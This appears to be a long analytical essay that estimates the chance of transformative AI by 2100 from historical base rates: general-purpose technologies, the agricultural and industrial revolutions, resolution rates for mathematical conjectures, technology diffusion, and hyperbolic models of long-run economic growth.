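A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Eight date from before the fifteenth century. Seven date from the twentieth century: the motor vehicle, the airplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the Internet and biotechnology.

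If general purpose technologies arrive at a rate of seven a century, the chance of at least one more by 2100 is over 99%. This is weak evidence about transformative AI, because a technology can qualify without changing the world very much. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give six criteria in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The technology develops together with others that support it, makes many new inventions possible, and helps to transform social, political and economic life. It also has no close substitutes, has applications across much of the economy, and starts out crude. They deliberately exclude effects on economic growth from the definition. Lasers qualify, since astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them, but they fitted into the existing economy without much disruption.

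The criteria are also easiest to apply in hindsight. Bekar and colleagues say the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but there is no definite date when it became one. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics, but engineers couldn't make them efficient enough for widespread use, so they are not on the list. To work out how often promising technologies succeed, we would also need to count candidates like fuel cells.

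Even among the successes, the count depends on how strictly historians define a world-changing technology. Some scholars recognise only three since the Industrial Revolution began: steam, electricity and, more controversially, information technology. A rate of three in about 250 years implies roughly a 60% chance of another by 2100. In his review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) asks why the book's longer list includes the wheel but not the screw, the pulley or the ball bearing, and whether "factory production" is a technique.

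The longer list gives only a rough estimate of the chance of another change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two such changes among 24 technologies is a rate of one in twelve, which at seven technologies a century gives about a 35% chance of another by 2100. This calculation combines the fast arrival of recent technologies with a success rate taken from all of history, though none of the eleven technologies from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries brought about a third revolution. It also assumes that general-purpose technologies caused the first two, but Mokyr notes that, according to the book itself, steam power was a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution.

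Smaller upheavals have been routine for 150 years. The economist Brad DeLong estimates in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air* that roughly a fifth of the economy has been transformed every thirty years since 1870. AI could easily match that and still fall well short of the definition of transformative AI.

### Two revolutions, counted by years and by births

The definition of transformative AI refers to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so they are the most direct precedents. Two revolutions in about 120 centuries is a rate of 1.7% a century, or 1.2% for the 74 years left in this one.

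This way of counting gives a century with five million people alive the same chance of a revolution as a century with eight billion. Since people make the inventions, it may be better to count how many people have lived. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives the usual estimate of about 117 billion, of whom about 108 billion were born between 8000 BCE and 2022. Extending the period back to 10,000 BCE and forward to the end of 2026 raises the second figure to about 109 billion. According to the United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), another 9.3 billion people will be born from 2027 to 2100.

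The calculation is as follows:

- Two revolutions in 109 billion births is one per 54.5 billion.
- At that rate, 9.3 billion births should bring 9.3/54.5, or about 0.17 revolutions.
- If revolutions happen at random at this average rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^−0.17, or about 16%.

So the same two events give a chance of 1.2% if we count years and 16% if we count births. For the whole twenty-first century, which has about 12.9 billion births, the figures are 1.7% and 21%.

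Counting births has the advantage that the starting point hardly matters. If we start with the first modern humans around 190,000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE, the rate per century falls from 1.7% to 0.1%. The chance based on births falls only from 16% to 15%, because so few people were born before 10,000 BCE.

The estimate of births is rough. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a post on a personal website, describes a failed attempt to reproduce PRB's figures and questions PRB's assumption that people before the modern era lived only about ten years on average. A life expectancy that low requires a very high birth rate. If the true number of births before 1750 was half of PRB's estimate, the chance of another revolution by 2100 rises to about 25%.

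A bigger problem is that the estimate rests on only two revolutions. The standard 95% confidence interval for a rate based on two events runs from about an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times it. With the rate measured per birth, that gives a chance of between 2% and 46% of another revolution by 2100. Most of the people counted also had no opportunity to do research, so a birth in 3000 BCE probably contributed less to the chance of a revolution than one today. Davidson's upper limit of 1/130 for this class uses the same two revolutions but weights each year by the amount of technological progress in it. The figure is an upper limit because AGI is only one of the developments that could cause a third revolution.

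### Mathematical conjectures and the year 2026

Davidson regards mathematical conjectures as the least relevant class, but the data on them are better, partly because they include failures. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Asya Bergal, describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The researchers used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. A conjecture still open after 80 years counts as having survived at least 80 years, so it still contributes to the estimate.

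The results closely fit a half-life of 117 years. Mathematicians resolve half of the conjectures within 117 years and half of the remainder in the next 117. This implies a chance of about 0.6% (1/170) a year, however long a conjecture has already been open. Over the 74 years to 2100, the chance is 35%. The table's figure for AGI is lower because Davidson's formula also reduces the probability to account for 70 years of failure.

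Bergal mentions several possible biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Especially hard conjectures may also become more famous, which would make the estimate too long. There are also few data points for the most recent hundred years.

In 2026 AI began to solve problems that had resisted mathematicians for generations. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about polynomials. On August 1, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude,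 the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026).

At the base rate, the Riemann hypothesis had about a 0.6% chance of being solved in 2026, the same as in 1926. One success against those odds would prove little, because improbable things often happen. But the base rate comes from a period when only people did the work, and AI now does some of it. If AI raised annual mathematical effort tenfold, and each unit of effort were as productive as before, the half-life of an open conjecture would drop from 117 years to about 12, and the chance of solving a given conjecture within a decade would rise from 6% to 45%.

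The change may also go beyond the amount of effort. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes two occasions when OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Pro solved, on its first attempt, a problem on which the mathematician Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time. Even experts found it hard to judge how fast AI was improving at mathematics. In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding material. Four months later the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

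We can't estimate a new base rate from these successes. News reports cover the conjectures AI has solved and rarely the ones it tried and failed to solve, so they have the same bias as Davidson's eleven technologies. It would be more informative to count how many of the conjectures on AI Impacts' list that were still open in 2020 have since been resolved.

A yearly rate for AGI can become outdated quickly if the kind of effort going into it changes, and AI now does a growing share of AI research.

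### Sudden jumps in technological trends

Even if AGI is likely by 2100, it might come gradually or all at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked at how often a technology jumps far ahead of its previous trend.

AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention raises it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of at least 100 years "large", and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be well outside it.

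The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, although *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) gives the number as 37. Twelve trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump, and ten events accounted for all of these jumps. By a looser standard, 20 trends had some jump of ten years or more.

Some of the jumps were very large. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed about 2,000 years ahead. But the researchers found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, won a major competition in 2012.

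The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers a second sample of 50 technologies and finds "big" jumps in 12 of them, or 24%. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post assumes at one point, the share would fall to 8%.

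Both percentages cover the whole recorded history of a trend, which may be centuries long, so the chance for a shorter period is smaller. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, which gives about a 7% chance of one in a given trend between now and 2100.

A jump in one measure of performance is also different from a jump in social impact. Nuclear weapons greatly increased the explosive energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective. Penicillin changed medicine, yet the decline in American syphilis deaths did not jump ten years ahead of its trend. The study is therefore better evidence about how much warning people might get than about whether transformative AI will arrive this century, since a steady trend can also reach AGI by 2100 if it is fast enough.

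### From invention to everyday use

A technology has to spread before it can transform the economy, and this has often taken decades. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and the large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

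The delay was mostly due to how factories were designed. A steam engine drove a long central shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. As Bekar and colleagues explain, the machines that needed the most power no longer had to be near the shaft, so managers could arrange machines in the order of production. This often required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked.

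In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. This lag ends when a country first uses the technology, so widespread use took longer. But the average includes many poor countries that adopted late, and a technology can transform the leading economies first.

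The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the changes that people and organisations make to use them. Better methods may arrive every few months, but a hospital still has to test a new system, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Adoption is especially slow where errors are dangerous. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

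The data on adoption since 2023 only partly fit this view. AI use has spread very quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts the share of American adults who use ChatGPT at 18% in 2023 and 44% in February 2026, although the wording of the question changed slightly. A survey reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* found that the share of employees using AI rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in early 2026.

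But use is often shallow. Only 13% of the employees used AI daily. Tech Newsday also cites a separate survey in which more than 80% of companies using AI had not yet seen productivity gains from lower costs or better use of staff. We would expect this a few years after a technology arrives, based on David's account of electricity.

The surveys also disagree about how many people use chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 51% of American adults did not use them in February 2026, while Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2026) reported that 52% were using one every week. These figures can't both be right for the same population. Edison's figure rose to 65% by May, so use was growing fast by its measure, but the exact level is uncertain.

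Prices are the strongest evidence that AI could spread faster than electricity did. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year over the previous three years. They found no other transformative technology whose price had fallen as quickly, not even DNA sequencing or lithium batteries. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. Users also need no new buildings or wiring, because they can access AI through computers they already own.

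Cheap AI still has to be good enough to do the job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Businesses may be slow to reorganise around AI partly because it can't yet replace a whole worker. If future systems can, they could also do some of the reorganising, which electric motors could not. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still apply to laws, safety testing and people's willingness to hand over decisions, but less to the shortage of people skilled in using the technology.

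Slow adoption is also a weaker objection to transformative AI this century than it first appears, because several decades from now is still well before 2100. In *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum understands Narayanan to expect gradual progress to AGI, or something very much like it, over the next few decades, and wonders how "normal" such a technology would be. The reader admits to possibly misunderstanding the view, but if that reading is right, Narayanan and people who expect rapid change disagree more about the speed of the transition than about whether it will happen by 2100.

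The delay matters more for forecasts that put much of the probability late in the century. If AGI's effects take 45 years to become transformative, AGI has to arrive by 2055 for that to happen by 2100. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this lowers the chance of transformative effects by 2100 from 17% to 7%. A 20-year delay lowers it to 13%. Someone who is confident that AGI will arrive by 2040 can accept a 45-year delay and still expect transformative effects by 2085.

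## Ten thousand years of accelerating growth

Two revolutions are very little to base a probability on. Estimates of gross world product give forecasters more data, because they also cover the long periods between the revolutions. They show that the world economy has tended to grow faster as it has got larger. If this continued, growth would become explosive this century.

### Estimating output back to 10,000 BCE

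Nobody measured world output in ancient or medieval times, so researchers estimate the number of people and multiply it by average income. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so average income changed little and early growth in output came mostly from population growth.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, compiled one such series for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1400 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Most of the later ones, and the incomes, come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by $400 a year, Maddison's figure for subsistence in 1990 prices, and got an output of $1.6 billion. The doubling times in the last column follow from the output figures.

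| Year | People (millions) | Income per person | World output (billions) | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 | 1,800 years |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | 830 years |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | 220 years |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 | 49 years |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 | 39 years |
| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36,806 | 18 years |
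| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | 19 years |

The early figures are very rough. Roodman uses error ranges from a historical database built for climate modelling, which are ±1% for 2000, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. Different authors' population figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because they have mostly copied and adjusted one another's numbers. McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally pulled their own estimates "out of the sky".

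Estimates of income before 1500 are partly guesswork too. For the years between the dates Maddison covers, Roodman assumes income rose and fell with population. In the resulting series, income per person drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became better off.

Growth must have been much slower in the distant past. Between 1500 and 1820, world output doubled about every 220 years. If it had always grown at that rate, world output in 10,000 BCE would have been a small fraction of one cent. Researchers disagree about when growth sped up and whether it did so steadily or in a few jumps.

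### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a reason for steady acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). One person's use of a plough prevents others from using it, but any number of people can use the idea of a plough at once. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, a population twice as large has twice as many ideas, and everyone benefits from all of them. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people:

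growth rate of technology = *a* × population.

Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until people are back at subsistence. Suppose land is fixed and output equals technology times population to the power 2/3. Output per person is then technology divided by the cube root of population. It stays at subsistence only if population rises about 3% for every 1% improvement in technology. The growth rate of population is therefore 3*a* × population, so a population twice as large also grows twice as fast. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250.

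Kremer fitted this relationship to population estimates going back a million years and tested it on societies that had no contact with one another. About 12,000 years ago, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. If larger populations have more ideas, the largest region should have been the most advanced when Europeans restored contact. In Kremer's comparison for 1500, quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, the Old World had the best technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs, bone needles and a way to make fire. Collins adds in *More people, more ideas* that Kremer included tiny Flinders Island, and that population density rose with land area across all five regions.

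The order is what the theory predicts, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. Population size explains differences between societies that were in contact much less well. China had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain and was about as advanced, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Kremer's model can allow for this, because in it ideas spread between connected countries and only their combined population matters, but then it doesn't explain why growth took off in one small country.

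The link between technology and population has also broken down. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, because richer families have had fewer children. A commenter on a forum copy of Roodman's work thinks this was to be expected, because any model of early growth fits well for a while and then stops working.

Output may be a better measure than population of how much a society can innovate, since richer societies spend more on research. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, factories and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so it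 adds four units of each input instead of one, raising each from two to six. Output then grows by a factor of nine, to 36. Growth accelerates even though both generations reinvest the same share of output.

### The mathematics of hyperbolic growth

A simple formula covers all these cases. If *Y* is output and *g* is its growth rate, then

*g* = *s* × *Y*^*B*,

where *s* is a constant. When *B* is 0, growth stays at the same percentage forever, which is ordinary exponential growth. When *B* is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. For any *B* above 0, growth is hyperbolic: it speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

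To find the date, consider the quantity *Y*^(−*B*), which shrinks as output grows. Under the formula, it falls by the same amount, *s* × *B*, every year. It therefore reaches zero after *Y*^(−*B*)/(*s* × *B*) years, which equals

1/(*B* × *g*).

Output becomes infinite when *Y*^(−*B*) reaches zero. With *B* = 0.55, close to Roodman's estimate, and current growth of 3% a year, this takes 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Counting from the end of 2026, the date would be 2087.

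We can check this by adding up the doublings. Each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. The first doubling takes 19 years, and the next three take 13, 9 and 6. Infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years. Growth would reach 4% a year around 2042, 6% around 2057, and the 30% threshold for explosive growth around 2081.

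The result is sensitive to both inputs. If current growth were 2% instead of 3%, the wait would be 91 years, ending after 2100. With growth of 3% and *B* = 0.45, the wait would be 74 years, ending only just within this century.

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied this kind of formula to two thousand years of population data. They calculated, evidently with some humour, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world has about eight billion people.

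### Roodman's model with random shocks

History is much less regular than the formula. A plague or war can set an economy back, and the loss then slows growth for a long time afterwards, because a smaller economy produces fewer innovations. Kremer's statistical method treated each period's error separately and did not include these lasting effects. Roodman used mathematics developed for pricing stock options to include them. Put informally, the equation is

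growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B* + *δ* + random shock.

The term *δ* represents the gradual loss of productive capacity, for example when skills are forgotten. Roodman fitted the equation to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and *δ* is close to zero. The value of *s* is 0.000147 when output is measured in billions of dollars.

Roodman then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so the model describes the overall path well. But the shocks greatly affect timing. Of the twenty simulated histories that Roodman plots, one reaches infinite output before 3000 BCE, and others have not done so by 5000 CE.

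Starting the simulations from output in 2019 gives a median date for infinite output of 2047. The 95% confidence range for this median is 16 years either way. Growth would pass 30% a year a few years before output became infinite. The dates vary with the data:

| Data used | *B* | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, ten-year steps after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
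| The same, with early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, ten-year steps after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Population instead of output | 0.56 | 2175 |

Errors in the ancient data hardly affect the predicted date. When Roodman lowered the oldest figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, the median moved by only three years. Recent data matter much more. With data only up to 2000, the median was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data made it 16 years later. The predicted date receded almost as fast as time passed, which counts against the forecast.

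The preferred median is also 40 years earlier than the 2087 from the simple calculation, although *B* is the same, because the growth rates differ. Roodman's model calculates growth from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate. For 2019 output of $73,640 billion, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, while actual growth was about 3%. At 7%, the wait is 1/(0.55 × 0.07), or about 26 years, which gives a date in the mid-2040s.

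The model therefore assumes that growth will jump back to its long-run curve immediately. If growth had done so in 2019, the world economy would now be growing by nearly 10% a year, but it is growing far more slowly. The calculation that starts from 3% growth is more realistic, although it still assumes that growth will soon begin to rise again.

Roodman tested for such failures by fitting the model to the data before each date and comparing its forecast with what happened. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. Since 1990, output has been consistently low relative to the forecasts. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. Instead, growth in the nineteenth century was faster than earlier history implied, and recent growth has been slower.

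### What infinite output means

Output can't be infinite, so the formula has to fail before the date when it predicts infinite output. Physicists get similar infinities when they apply an equation outside the conditions it was made for. The infinity shows that something missing from the equation has become important, but it doesn't show what will happen instead.

Roodman names several such omissions. New inventions take time to spread, whereas the equation assumes they raise output everywhere at once. With realistic delays, output would become enormous but stay finite. The equation also leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added them to a simulation and let economic activity use them up, output shot up and then collapsed. Roodman concludes that the economy is unstable in the long run and could grow explosively or shrink drastically.

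The extrapolation also can't show which technology would accelerate growth, because its only data are dates and amounts of output. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration, but this judgement comes from knowing about AI and can't be derived from the growth record.

Under the model, the probability that output will never become infinite is less than one in 10^68. This is the figure most likely to mislead, because it accounts only for random shocks and assumes the equation is exactly right. The chance that the equation no longer applies is far larger, and recent growth suggests that it is substantial.

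### Hanson's sequence of eras

The economist Robin Hanson replaces the single curve with a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits this model to estimates of world output over two million years, based on DeLong's data.

| Era | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
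| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A new era starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. Suppose a new sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 900 years. At first the whole economy grows by little more than 0.1% a year, and hardly anyone would notice a change. After about a century the new sector is as large as everything else, and soon afterwards the whole economy doubles in little more than 15 years. This could make a transition look sudden even though the new sector grew at a constant rate.

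In Hanson's fitted model, farming largely replaced hunting, so the transition between them was sharp. Industry and farming complemented each other, so the next transition was gradual, and industry becomes the largest part of the economy only in 2020.

Hanson extrapolates by assuming that the next era will resemble the earlier ones. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 246 from hunting to farming and by about 144 from farming to industry. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives 1.3 or 2.3 weeks for the next era. To date the next transition, Hanson assumes that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings. One way of counting them gives 1976 or 1996. Another gives 2067 or 2075, or 2120 if the growth of animal brains before humans counts as an era.

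Two transitions are a weak basis for such exact numbers. The estimates also depend on how the model combines the eras. A simpler version adds them together and needs four eras to fit the data. It gives the industrial era a doubling time of 15 years, so the next era's could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

Growth since the paper appeared also counts against the version with a 6.3-year doubling time. In that version, the industrial and farming parts of the world economy become equal in size around 2020, when overall growth should be halfway between their two rates, at about 5.5% a year. Actual growth was little more than half that.

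This version of the paper says it is hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change is likely within a century. The abstract of another version says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new era in that time, which describes the evidence more fairly.

### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little support in the historical data for a smooth acceleration of growth before the Industrial Revolution. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

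The good fit of a hyperbolic curve to the whole record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose there had been no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth since. Fitting the formula to this history would give a *B* well above 0, because growth was higher when the economy was larger, even though growth jumped only once and did not keep accelerating. The two theories make different predictions about the millennia before the Industrial Revolution, where the data are worst.

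Garfinkel therefore fitted the formula only to population data up to 1700. The confidence interval for *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data are consistent both with no acceleration before 1700 (*B* = 0) and with growth that would eventually lead to infinite output (*B* = 0.4). When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, *B* was significantly above zero for most of the record, but this result depended on a single data point for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, around the start of farming.

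Garfinkel leans towards the view that the Industrial Revolution changed how growth works. Earlier economies got almost all their energy from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, so it was very hard to raise the amount of energy each person could use. Much of China's growth before 1800 came from new crops and newly cleared land. Most prominent economic historians also describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past. On this view, the growth rate rose to a new level when some barrier disappeared.

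Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, while any value above 0 leads to infinite output. Garfinkel agreed that whether *B* is above 0 was the more important question. Roodman also accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and had found in his own tests that chance did not fully explain growth in the nineteenth century.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended smooth acceleration with a calculation. By the usual estimates, the world economy grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. The same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have meant a 13,000-fold increase. The estimates show an increase of less than fiftyfold, so growth must have sped up well before the Industrial Revolution.

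However, the argument depends heavily on one uncertain number, the population in 1 CE. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would give a hundredfold increase, which is not far from the usual estimates. A doubling would require about 219 million people in 1 CE instead of 168 million, which is 30% more and well within the 75% margin of error. Christiano provisionally accepted that the data for this period are too poor to settle the matter.

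Christiano still prefers the smooth model because it is simpler. A theory with three separate eras has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. He also points out that growth clearly accelerated over several centuries after 1500, a period with better data. Garfinkel replies that he would expect a messy transition to take a few centuries, and that a single equation with fixed constants is unlikely to describe foragers, farmers and factory workers equally well.

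The two descriptions may also be more similar than they look. The economic historian Anton Howes points out in the same discussion that each innovation raises output by a limited amount and then stops adding to growth. Growth looks smooth when many innovations come close together, and the economy seems to stagnate when they are further apart. Total output can also hide important changes. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised it, because most of the economy was farming.

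Garfinkel's criticism seems right about the ancient data, which can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Karnofsky, whose argument relies on smooth acceleration, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)" in *A note on historical economic growth*. But the criticism doesn't apply to the large increase in growth since 1500, which both theories have to explain.

### The chance of another jump by 2100

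Kremer's theory on its own gives little reason to expect another acceleration this century. If ideas come from people and population growth is slowing, the supply of ideas will grow more slowly too. Acceleration would have to come from something else that produces ideas, so under this theory the forecast depends on whether machines can do research.

Roodman's model makes a jump by 2100 almost certain if the old pattern still holds, though starting from 3% growth leaves just enough time. The probability of a jump is therefore roughly the probability that the pattern will resume within the next decade or two. A probability close to 100% is hard to justify, because growth has fallen short of the curve for several decades, for reasons that may be permanent. A forecaster who gives the pattern a one-in-four chance of resuming in time would put the probability of a jump at about 25% before considering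 any other cause.

If growth comes in jumps, we can count how often they have happened, as we did earlier with the two revolutions. This time we measure the wait between jumps in doublings of output, because Christiano expects it to depend on how fast the economy is already growing. In Roodman's longest series, output has doubled about 21 times since one million BCE, and growth has jumped twice. At 3% growth, output will double about 3.2 more times by 2100. At the past rate of two jumps in 21 doublings, the chance of at least one more jump by then is 1 − *e*^(−3.2 × 2/21), or about 26%. If growth slows to 2%, the chance is about 18%.

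These figures are higher than the 16% from counting births and far higher than the 1.2% from counting years, because the recent past contains a much larger share of all doublings than of all years. They are based on the same two events and are just as uncertain.

Garfinkel thinks two past jumps imply a better than even chance of at least one more, but the next one could be centuries away. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more jumps. Christiano's answer to whether the record points to another acceleration soon is "maybe, maybe not", which is still much less confident than the common assumption that growth this century will be like growth in the last.

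## Steady growth since 1950 and what automation could change

Good data support the assumption that growth this century will resemble growth in the last one, and these data are much better than those on ancient growth. In the richest countries, income per person has risen at a nearly constant rate since the late nineteenth century, through successive waves of automation. Whether AI could break this pattern depends on why growth has been so steady.

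### Two per cent a year since the 1880s

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, reports in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2.0% a year since the 1880s. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises sixteenfold in 140. Growth stayed steady even as Americans adopted electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Jones raises the possibility that these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same for a while longer.

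Economists use the United States to represent the technological frontier. Poorer countries can grow faster for a time by copying what richer ones already do, as China did at around 10% a year. World output has grown at about 3% a year, because it includes population growth and this catch-up growth, but its growth rate hasn't risen for decades either.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough base rate for when such a trend will break. If each of 150 steady years counts as a year in which the trend could have broken but didn't, the chance that it lasts another 74 years is 151/225, or 67%. That leaves a 33% chance of a break by 2100, which could be a slowdown as easily as an acceleration.

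Economists have been far more confident than this. Davidson cites a survey in which experts forecast growth in world output per person up to 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1% a year, and every one of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey gave them growth data only for 1900 to 2000, didn't mention advanced AI, and had no questions about outcomes with less than a 10% chance.

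Some economists expect growth to slow. Robert Gordon makes the best-known case in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Electric light, running water, cars and antibiotics changed almost every part of daily life between 1870 and 1970, and a country can make each of those changes only once. Computers have since transformed communication and entertainment but done much less for food, housing and transport. American output per hour of work grew by about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by only 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Gordon adds that the population is ageing and that education levels are no longer rising as they once did.

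### More researchers for the same growth

Growth has stayed at a steady 2% while research effort has increased hugely. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, which is the growth rate that research produces divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending, including spending on equipment, by the wages of highly skilled workers.

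Computer chips are Bloom and colleagues' best-known example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity has fallen by about 94%. Bloom and colleagues found declines everywhere they looked, in industries, products and individual firms. Research productivity for the US economy as a whole halves every 13 years, according to a passage from the study quoted in David Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*.

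The country must therefore double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. The effective number of researchers has grown by 4.3% a year since 1930, doubling every 16 or 17 years. That is slightly too slow, which is consistent with the slowdown Gordon describes.

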